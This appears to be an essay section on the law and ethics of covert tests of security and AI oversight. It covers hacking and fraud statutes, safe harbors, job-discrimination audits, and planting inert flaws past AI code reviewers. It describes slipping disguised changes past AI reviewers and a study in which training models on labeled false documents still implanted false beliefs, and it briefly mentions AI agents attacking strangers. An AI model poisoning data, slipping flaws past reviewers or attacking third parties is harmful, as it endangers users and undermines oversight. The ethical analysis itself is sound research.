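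An outsider without authorization is subject to laws written mainly for break-ins and fraud. The principal US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized. It also prohibits knowingly sending code and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of a program or system.

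The ban on unauthorized access is hard to apply to the opening case, because anyone may propose a change to a public project. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license-plate database in exchange for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, however bad his reason. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial court ruled that researchers who planned to open fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination would not violate the CFAA merely by breaking the sites' terms of service. Other courts don't have to follow that decision.

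The ban on damage is more of a concern, because planting an exploit, unlike reading a database, changes a program. A prosecutor could easily describe a working security hole as damage. An inert one is a harder case, because the program works exactly as before but the company can no longer trust the code until someone removes the hole.

The CFAA also allows private lawsuits, usually if the violation caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Those losses can include the cost of investigating. A company could easily spend 50 hours of staff time, or $5,000 at $100 an hour, checking whether a stranger had planted anything else. The company would still have to show that the researcher violated the CFAA.

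Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security. It clearly protects someone who finds a vulnerability and reports it. A researcher who plants one could argue that the flaw under investigation is in the review process, but would have to explain how adding a vulnerability to someone's product was designed to avoid harm. Using an inert exploit makes that easier to argue, but prosecutors could still reject the argument.

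The policy also gives incomplete protection to people who only look for flaws. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and it applies only to charges under the CFAA. It would not have protected Coalfire's testers, who were charged under Iowa's burglary and trespass laws.

### The British law and its proposed reform

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorized access to a computer even if the person means well and does no damage. It is a more serious offense to commit an unauthorized act intending to impair a computer or program, or being reckless about whether the act will do so. An act is authorized only if the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done, or has consent from someone who is. The Iowa case depended on a similar test. Permission from someone who only works with the system may not count.

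Recklessness could matter for tests that use AI agents. A tester who intends no harm might still be reckless if they give an agent open internet access knowing that similar agents have attacked strangers. After the incidents of 2026, any tester will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen such an attack.

The Act as passed contained no defense for security research in the public interest, and British security firms have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, if they met certain safeguards. That wording offers no obvious protection to someone who creates a vulnerability.

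In the same month, Portugal's new cybersecurity law exempted some good-faith researchers from punishment, but only if they look for vulnerabilities they did not create themselves and do not deceive people to gain access. An uninvited covert test with a planted exploit would fail both conditions.

### Can a covert test be fraud?

Researchers who worry about hacking laws may overlook laws against fraud. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, whose definition of deception applied to the opening case, argue that fraud laws raise separate problems for computer science and that researchers have had little guidance on them. For example, a researcher who shows they were allowed to use GitHub could still face a charge of lying to the people there.

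US wire fraud requires a scheme that uses electronic communications across state lines to obtain money or property by lying. The researcher in the opening case mainly wants information about how the engineer behaves, which probably doesn't meet that requirement. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving people of information they need to make economic decisions does not deprive them of property.

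The legal risk grows when money is involved. A tester might take a paid job under a false name to get access to a pipeline, or collect a reward for reporting a flaw that the tester had planted. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who uses a lie to obtain money can be guilty of wire fraud even without intending to leave the victim worse off financially. A tester who lied to get a paid job could therefore be convicted even if they did the work well.

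The UK's Fraud Act 2006 similarly makes a dishonest false statement a crime if the speaker intends to gain money or property, cause someone to lose it, or expose someone to the risk of losing it. A tester who submits an inert code change under a false name would rarely meet that description, but one who submits an exploitable flaw to banking software might, if they meant to expose customers to the risk of losing money.

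None of these statutes distinguishes between finding flaws and planting them. Fraud depends on the lie and what it is meant to obtain, so a researcher who invents an identity to look for existing flaws could also be at risk. A researcher who uses a real name and plants nothing faces little risk under fraud law. Breaking a platform's rules can still lead to a ban or a civil claim, even if it is not a crime. Reddit, for example, threatened legal action after the Zurich experiment.

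### What do safe harbors for AI research protect?

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish or sue people who follow certain rules. Many technology companies offer one to researchers who report security flaws, but it was long unclear whether those promises covered other problems with AI, such as a model that gives dangerous advice. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing the companies' models in good faith.

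In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with outside security researchers, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized and not to take legal action over it. This agreement has one advantage for researchers over the Justice Department's policy, which is that it comes from the party most likely to sue.

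Such promises mostly concern probing a system to see what it does. If a company makes its AI reviewer available for testing, a researcher could rely on such a promise to try hundreds of disguised flaws on the reviewer. Slipping a fake change past the company's engineer is legally riskier, because programs that reward researchers for finding flaws commonly forbid them to deceive staff, and a promise that doesn't mention planted material is weak protection for someone who plants it.

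A safe harbor also covers only what the company controls. If the AI reviewer runs on GitHub, the company can promise not to sue over a false account there, but GitHub can still close the account. If the fake change spreads to an open-source project, the company's promise does not bind that project's maintainers.

A company could write a safe harbor that does cover planting. It would have to specify which repositories outsiders may use, require them to register each item with a named contact beforehand, and limit how many items can be in place at once. The company would also have to ask its engineers first whether they agree to be deceived, since its promise not to sue doesn't give their consent.

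## Can a test be justified when nobody responsible has agreed?

A covert test that nobody responsible has agreed to can be justified in principle, but an outsider can rarely meet the conditions alone. Suppose the researcher in the opening case asks the company for permission and it refuses. The researcher has good reason to think the company's code review is careless, and many people depend on its product. Would it be wrong to send the fake change anyway?

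### Reasons to go ahead

A senior manager can approve a test without telling the engineer being tested, so the test can be realistic even though real attackers don't ask for permission. Managers need to be unaware of a test only if it tests the managers themselves. The outsider who tampered with Amazon Q, for example, claimed to be testing whether Amazon would publicly admit to bad security. Executives who had agreed to that test would have known which response would make them look good.

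A better argument for testing without permission is that owners can refuse for bad reasons. If researchers always need permission, the companies with the worst safeguards can stop anyone from finding out. Even a company that agrees may want something in return. Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to consider asking for permission, but warn that a vendor may try to steer the research. Programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws may also forbid them to publish, or make them wait a long time before they can.

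Companies sometimes silence researchers. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, mention a lawsuit that delayed publication of a 2013 USENIX Security Symposium paper until 2015. They also imagine a company that sues researchers and does not intend to fix a flaw in its product. If researchers report the flaw to this company first, it will stop them from warning anyone else, and its users will remain exposed. That is a good reason to publish without the company's permission, but a weaker reason to plant anything, because the flaw in the example already exists and the researchers only have to decide whom to tell.

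Public risk is the strongest argument for testing without agreement. A company may risk its own money, but its customers had no say in how carefully an engineer reviews a change, and they suffer if she misses an attack. Refusing a test is therefore not purely the company's business. But the same customers also suffer if the test goes wrong, and they haven't agreed to that risk either. A researcher who claims to act on their behalf has to be more careful with their safety than the company is.

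### Undercover reporters and fictitious job applicants

Many people already accept some deception of institutions that have not agreed to it. The US Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to avoid undercover methods unless open ones will not produce "information vital to the public". Some reporters have gone undercover to test school security. According to Santa Clara University's *stealth journalism*, some parents welcome these tests. Critics say the tests terrify children, disrupt lessons, waste police time and tell criminals which schools are vulnerable.

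A reporter's unannounced test of a school closely resembles a covert test of AI oversight. In both cases, the public depends on the institution, and warning the institution would let it prepare. But a reporter can end the test by walking out of the school, while a planted change or document stays in place until someone removes it. The school tests also show that a covert test can harm the people it is meant to protect, because the tests frightened children.

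Researchers who study discrimination send employers applications from fictitious people. In a 2004 American study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan gave these applicants names that sounded either White or African American. Applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews. Collins's *Ethical principles for trial design* uses the study as an example of research that would be pointless if employers had to consent. Governments have done similar work. Times Higher Education's *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* traces the method to an audit by the UK Parliament in the late 1960s, and reports that the US government has repeatedly audited racial discrimination in housing.

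*Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing* (Zschirnt, 2016) collects the arguments for these studies. Hiring is not a private matter, and discrimination in hiring is illegal. The researchers don't lure employers into doing anything unusual. They typically contact each company only once in a study, send two or three applications, quickly decline any interviews and publish only totals. Zschirnt concludes that a carefully planned study of this kind does not violate research ethics.

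Others have disagreed. Rolf Nygren, a Swedish law professor, advised a research ethics committee to reject two proposed studies because they could damage employers' reputations and finances. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, complained in 1998 that testers make innocent businesses waste resources.

Much of the defense also applies to sending a company a fake code change. Reviewing one more change is ordinary paid work, and a company that accepts changes from the public has invited strangers to send them, much as an employer invites applications. But discriminating against job applicants is illegal, unlike missing a security hole. A fake change may also end up in the product, whereas a fictitious applicant is gone after declining an interview.

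The parallel is weaker still for volunteer projects. The economists Peter Riach and Judith Rich defended deceiving employers partly by arguing that labor markets are already full of deception. Open-source projects, by contrast, depend on good faith. *Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects* (Win, Wang and Tan, 2023) describes the Minnesota patches as revealing an attack on the basic premise of open source, that anyone can contribute.

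### Reasons to hold back

The most basic objection to covert testing is that it uses people for a purpose they never accepted. Xiao and colleagues cite scholars who think this makes deception in research always wrong. That position is consistent, but it would rule out studies of job discrimination, which few people want to give up. A more moderate view is that researchers may deceive people in ways those people would probably accept if asked. The Linux maintainers already require an opt-in, so nobody can claim that they would probably consent to an unapproved test.

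Unpaid volunteers also bear much of the burden. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) warns that even experiments with automated reminders, meant to help people whose code changes have stalled, could pressure unpaid contributors and add to maintainers' emotional burden. It recommends opt-outs and limits on how many messages researchers send. Win and colleagues studied developers' existing discussions because they did not want to spam them with a survey, which is a much smaller imposition than a fake flaw.

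Banks and hospitals run software written by volunteers, so the public has as much interest in its safety as in the safety of commercial products. That is a reason for the organizations that rely on the software to pay for better review, but it doesn't oblige the volunteers to give more of their time.

Many testers acting alone can also swamp a project even if each sends only a few fake changes, just as uncoordinated companies could fill a conference workshop with test papers. Job-application studies customarily contact each employer only once, but many studies can still contact the same employer. Zschirnt and a colleague reviewed 43 such studies conducted between 1990 and 2015, and 32 of them took place after 2004. Zschirnt (2019) adds in *Research ethics in correspondence testing* that applying online has let researchers send more applications.

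Researchers could solve this problem by registering their tests and agreeing on a yearly limit for each project. But a limit works only if somebody can refuse tests that exceed it. Anyone who proposes a limit therefore accepts that someone other than the tester must approve the test.

Unapproved tests give real attackers an excuse. Someone caught planting malicious code can claim to be a researcher, and the claim becomes more believable as more researchers run such tests. Leaving a sealed description of the test with a trusted third party beforehand doesn't solve this, because an attacker could do the same and mention the description only if caught. To prevent that, the third party would have to verify the tester's identity, examine the planted item, and reveal every test on a fixed date. The tester would then no longer be acting alone, even if the pipeline owner still knew nothing.

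### When consequences and rights give different answers

People who have heard all these arguments can still disagree because they judge by different standards. Kohno and colleagues compare two of them. Consequentialists ask which action will have the best results for everyone, while deontologists ask what people owe one another and hold that some actions violate a person's rights even if they do more good than harm.

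Kohno and colleagues imagine a company whose AI matches job applicants with employers. Many people suspect that the AI is biased. Thieves steal the company's records, including every past application, and post them online. Many applicants ask for every copy to be deleted, and the public copies disappear, but a research group has kept one. Should the group use it to find out whether the AI is biased?

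The study should go ahead if only its consequences matter, because the thieves have already exposed the applicants and correcting the bias would help far more people find jobs. But a rights-based view implies that the researchers should leave the data alone, since the applicants have said they want it deleted and using it anyway treats them merely as a means of helping others. The researchers cannot solve this by asking for consent, because they would have to take the applicants' contact details from the stolen records.

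A covert test can divide people in the same way. Suppose the fake change takes an hour of the engineer's time and leads to improvements that protect a million customers. A consequentialist would find the test easier to defend if it protected ten million. But the engineer still had no chance to refuse, so someone who objects on her behalf has no reason to change their mind.

Even consequentialists disagree about whether to judge an action by what actually happened or by what was likely to happen. In another of the paper's scenarios, researchers scan the internet and accidentally crash insulin pumps in hospitals. In one variation, they knew a scan could crash machines but felt a moral duty to run it for the good of society. In another, they knew the risk and ran the scan to get a publication, and by luck nothing crashed.

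People deciding whether to run a test can only go by what is likely. Sending the Linux patches wasn't shown to be reasonable just because none of the flaws planted by University of Minnesota researchers reached users. A sense of duty doesn't justify a test either, because a well-meant scan can crash the same pumps as a malicious one.

Kohno and colleagues warn researchers against deciding what they want to do and then choosing the standard that permits it, though they don't say which standard is correct. USENIX suggests in its 2025 guidelines asking how someone not involved in the research would judge it.

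### An experiment on software popularity

A recent study shows that researchers can take this advice seriously and still leave the question of rights unresolved. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) studied whether attackers can get developers to install malicious software by making it look popular. They ran two experiments in 2023 on real software packages without their maintainers' consent.

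The first experiment used 622 new Python software packages. GitHub users can give a project a star, which works much like a "like". Shen and Sood randomly chose 100 packages and asked people they knew to star them. They also bought 50 stars each for 25 of the 100. Compared with untreated packages, those starred only by acquaintances gained a median of 19 added stars, and those that also received purchased stars gained a median of 69.

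In the second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times to inflate its public download count. The researchers compared these packages with 19,102 others.

Neither experiment had a detectable effect on how often people downloaded the packages afterwards. This is mildly reassuring, but the second experiment could rule out only increases of more than about 73% in average downloads, although its estimate for the typical package was more precise. Shen and Sood kept the manipulation small for ethical reasons, so they could not say what a large commercial campaign would achieve. Other testers will face the same trade-off, because keeping a test safe may make it too weak to answer the question.

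Shen and Sood defend the study mainly by pointing to its consequences. They added no malicious code, collected no sensitive data and chose packages that few people used, while attacks that rely on fake popularity are a growing threat. But they admit that nobody asked the maintainers for consent, and call this "a concern not dissolved by the null result". They argue that full consent would have made the experiments unrealistic.

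Their consequentialist case has weaknesses too. They paid a seller in a market that mostly serves people promoting disguised malware, according to earlier research they cite. There was also a real chance that the stars would work and steer developers toward packages chosen at random. In a Twitter experiment discussed by The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, job candidates whose tweets received extra attention got 0.4 more job offers on average than the control group. Some of those offers may have come at other candidates' expense.

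Shen and Sood also suggest ways to avoid the problem in future. Maintainers could join a register of people willing to take part in such experiments. Researchers could ask developers to choose between descriptions of imaginary packages, or test whether AI coding agents prefer packages with more stars. These methods would not answer exactly the same question, but they would have been a sensible place to start.

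### Eight conditions for an unapproved test

The arguments on both sides suggest what a researcher would have to show before testing without permission:

- **Necessity:** An announced test, a copy of the system or existing records cannot settle the question.
- **Public importance:** The answer matters enough to people at risk to justify deceiving someone.
- **An institution as the target:** The test measures how an organization performs, not how one person does.
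- **Verified inertness:** Someone independent has tried to make the planted item cause harm and has failed.
- **Bounded reach:** Something other than the safeguard under test keeps the item away from third parties.
- **Independent prior review:** People with the right expertise and no stake in the result can forbid the test.
- **Prompt disclosure:** The tester tells the owner and the overseers as soon as the test is over.
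- **No punishment of individuals:** Nobody loses pay, work or reputation because of the result.

Xiao and colleagues argue for fewer conditions. They would allow deception in security research if no less deceptive method would work, the study is valuable enough, and bystanders face little or no harm.

Few people dispute that covert tests should be run only when necessary, but researchers claim necessity too easily. According to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, deception in online studies is not rare and is not usually justified by a lack of honest alternatives. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that a covert test is necessary. In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) look for lessons in medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. One guideline for those trials is to document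 failed attempts to use other methods.

The most important disagreement is over whether these conditions can ever replace permission. Sen and colleagues say that researchers who cannot get individual consent should get approval from the community, for example from a platform's administrators or moderators. That standard rules out any unapproved test. It is a good rule for a forum or a volunteer project, because its leaders can speak for the people the test could harm. It is less convincing for a large company, whose managers may care more about its reputation than about its customers' safety.

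Independent review also has critics. Zschirnt cites the sociologist Robert Dingwall, who writes that French, German and Italian researchers value professional autonomy over a system of "command and control". Their objection is reasonable for an interview study, which a participant can end at any time, but weaker for a covert test, because people who don't know they are being tested cannot protect themselves.

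Researchers who study job discrimination also disagree about disclosure. One German team did not tell employers about its test, partly because the news could cause trouble for the employees who had made the hiring decisions. A Norwegian researcher, Arnfinn Midtbøen, contacted and interviewed employers afterwards. The German team's concern was reasonable, because an outsider cannot stop an employer from punishing someone. But keeping a planted exploit secret is much more dangerous than keeping a fictitious application secret. If a tester can protect the engineer only by hiding the exploit from the company, the tester should not plant it.

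ICML's organizers clearly believed that a covert check could justify punishment, but they had authority over the conference, and an unapproved tester has no such authority.

Studies that send fictitious job applications to large employers come close to meeting all eight conditions, even though no employer agrees to be studied. This is possible because the applications cannot hurt anyone outside the company. Tests of AI oversight usually involve some risk to outsiders.

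### Four proposals

The table applies the conditions to four possible tests. In the first, the company has authority over its own pipeline, so that test serves as a comparison for the other three.

| Condition | A company tests its own AI code review | An academic sends flawed changes to a volunteer project | A team posts labeled false documents online | An outsider plants an item after a vendor refuses |
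|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | For questions about everyday vigilance | Not before trying an announced or simulated test | Rarely, since the team can train its own model | Rarely |
| Public importance | Yes, if many people use the product | Yes, if many people use the software | Yes, if the false claims resemble a real danger | Yes, if a failure could hurt the public |
| Institution as target | Yes, if it counts results without names | No, because a few volunteers do the reviewing | Yes | Partly, because one engineer may decide the result |
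| Verified inertness | Yes | Not without the project's help | No | Not without the vendor's help |
| Bounded reach | Yes, with a separate block on releases | Not without the project's help | No | Not without the vendor's help |
| Independent prior review | Only if the company arranges it | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Prompt disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it won't reach every copy | Yes |
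| No punishment | Yes, if managers promise this beforehand | Uncertain, because reviews are public | Yes | Outside the tester's control |

The company's test is acceptable if its engineers have given standing consent.

The academic's proposal fails, but asking the project's leaders for permission would fix most of its problems. The leaders could keep the flawed changes out of releases, and maintainers who don't want to take part could say so. If the leaders refuse, the academic should accept their decision, because they speak for the people whose time the test would use.

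The labeled documents are less safe than they look. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on documents containing false claims. Some began with a warning that they were synthetic and had been inserted to make models believe something false. The models easily recognized these documents as false when asked, but training on them could still make the models treat the claims as true. Clear warnings weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods.

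A few false documents on the web would probably have less influence than documents chosen for training. But the team could not know how much influence its documents had, or recall them from every AI developer that had copied them. Labels may not help people who see the claim repeated elsewhere. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment in which just answering survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The team can avoid these problems by training its own model on the documents, as *Believe It or Not* did.

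### After the vendor says no

In the last proposal, the researcher has asked for permission and has some reason to distrust the answer. Suppose the company in the opening case sells its software to 300 hospitals, which use it to manage patient records. The researcher offers to run a covert test under the company's supervision. The company refuses without giving a reason.

The refusal could be self-serving or sensible, since the company may send updates to hospitals every day and have no reliable way to hold back a fake change. The researcher can't tell which, but can no longer argue that the company would probably have agreed. This isn't a reason to avoid asking, because a researcher who stays silent for fear of a refusal should be treated as if the company had refused.

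Kohno and colleagues recommend a method they call ethics modeling. The researcher lists everyone the decision could affect and what each has at stake. For each possible decision, the researcher works out the benefits, the harms and the effects on people's rights, with and without a real attacker.

In this case, the hospitals and their patients have the most at stake. The test might save them if a real attacker is coming, but otherwise it only puts them at risk. The engineer could lose time and perhaps her job, and she has had no chance to refuse. The company could lose its reputation and control over its own code. The researcher would like a publication and should disclose this, because it is a reason to overestimate the test's benefits.

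Some invented figures show how the consequences might compare. Suppose a successful attack has a 2% chance of happening in the next year and would take up 200 hours of staff time at each hospital, or 60,000 hours in total. Better code review would cut the chance to 1%, saving an expected 600 hours. The researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that a live test would persuade the company to improve its code review.

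Expected benefit = 0.25 × 600 = 150 hours

The company would spend 10 hours reviewing the fake changes and 50 hours checking whether the researcher had planted anything else. There is also a 0.5% chance that a fake hole would reach the hospitals and take 6,800 hours to remove.

Expected cost = 10 + 50 + (0.005 × 6,800) = 94 hours

The test seems worth doing only because these figures compare it with doing nothing. The researcher could instead test a copy of the AI reviewer and publish the results along with the company's refusal. If that had a 20% chance of persuading the company, it would save an expected 120 hours and lose the hospitals almost none. The live test would save 30 more hours than this but lose the hospitals 94. To be worthwhile, it would have to be about 16 percentage points more likely than the alternative to persuade the company (94 ÷ 600).

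A test might be justified by its consequences even when nobody responsible has agreed to it. If the company would ignore almost anything except a live demonstration, the alternative to a live test might have only a 5% chance of success. The live test would then add 120 hours of benefit, and its consequences would narrowly justify it. Someone who judges by rights would still object on behalf of the engineer and the hospitals, because nobody has asked for their consent.

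Even with favorable figures, the researcher has to trade safety against what the test can reveal. The researcher could keep the fake change away from hospitals by withdrawing it as soon as the AI reviewer responds. But the test would then show only what the AI reviewer does, which the researcher could probably have learned from a copy instead of the live system. To find out whether the engineer would approve the change, the researcher has to let it get closer to a release that only the company can block.

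The researcher also can't meet the condition on punishment. A study of job discrimination can hide each employer among hundreds of others, but this test involves one company and perhaps one engineer. Even if the paper doesn't name the engineer, the company's records will show who approved the change. An ethics board might approve the plan, but it could not protect the engineer's job or block the release.

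The researcher should therefore not plant the change, even if the company refused for bad reasons. If the AI reviewer is a commercial product, the researcher can still test it on a private project, within the seller's terms. The researcher can also look for real flaws in the company's public code. The company cannot veto most of this work.

The hospitals are in a stronger position than the researcher because they can ask the company why it refused and switch to another company if the answer is poor. Kohno and colleagues suggest looking for earlier decisions that would have prevented a dilemma, such as fitting better brakes to the runaway trolley in the trolley problem. Here, that could mean a clause in the hospitals' next contract that lets an independent tester run covert tests and lets the company's control team stop them.
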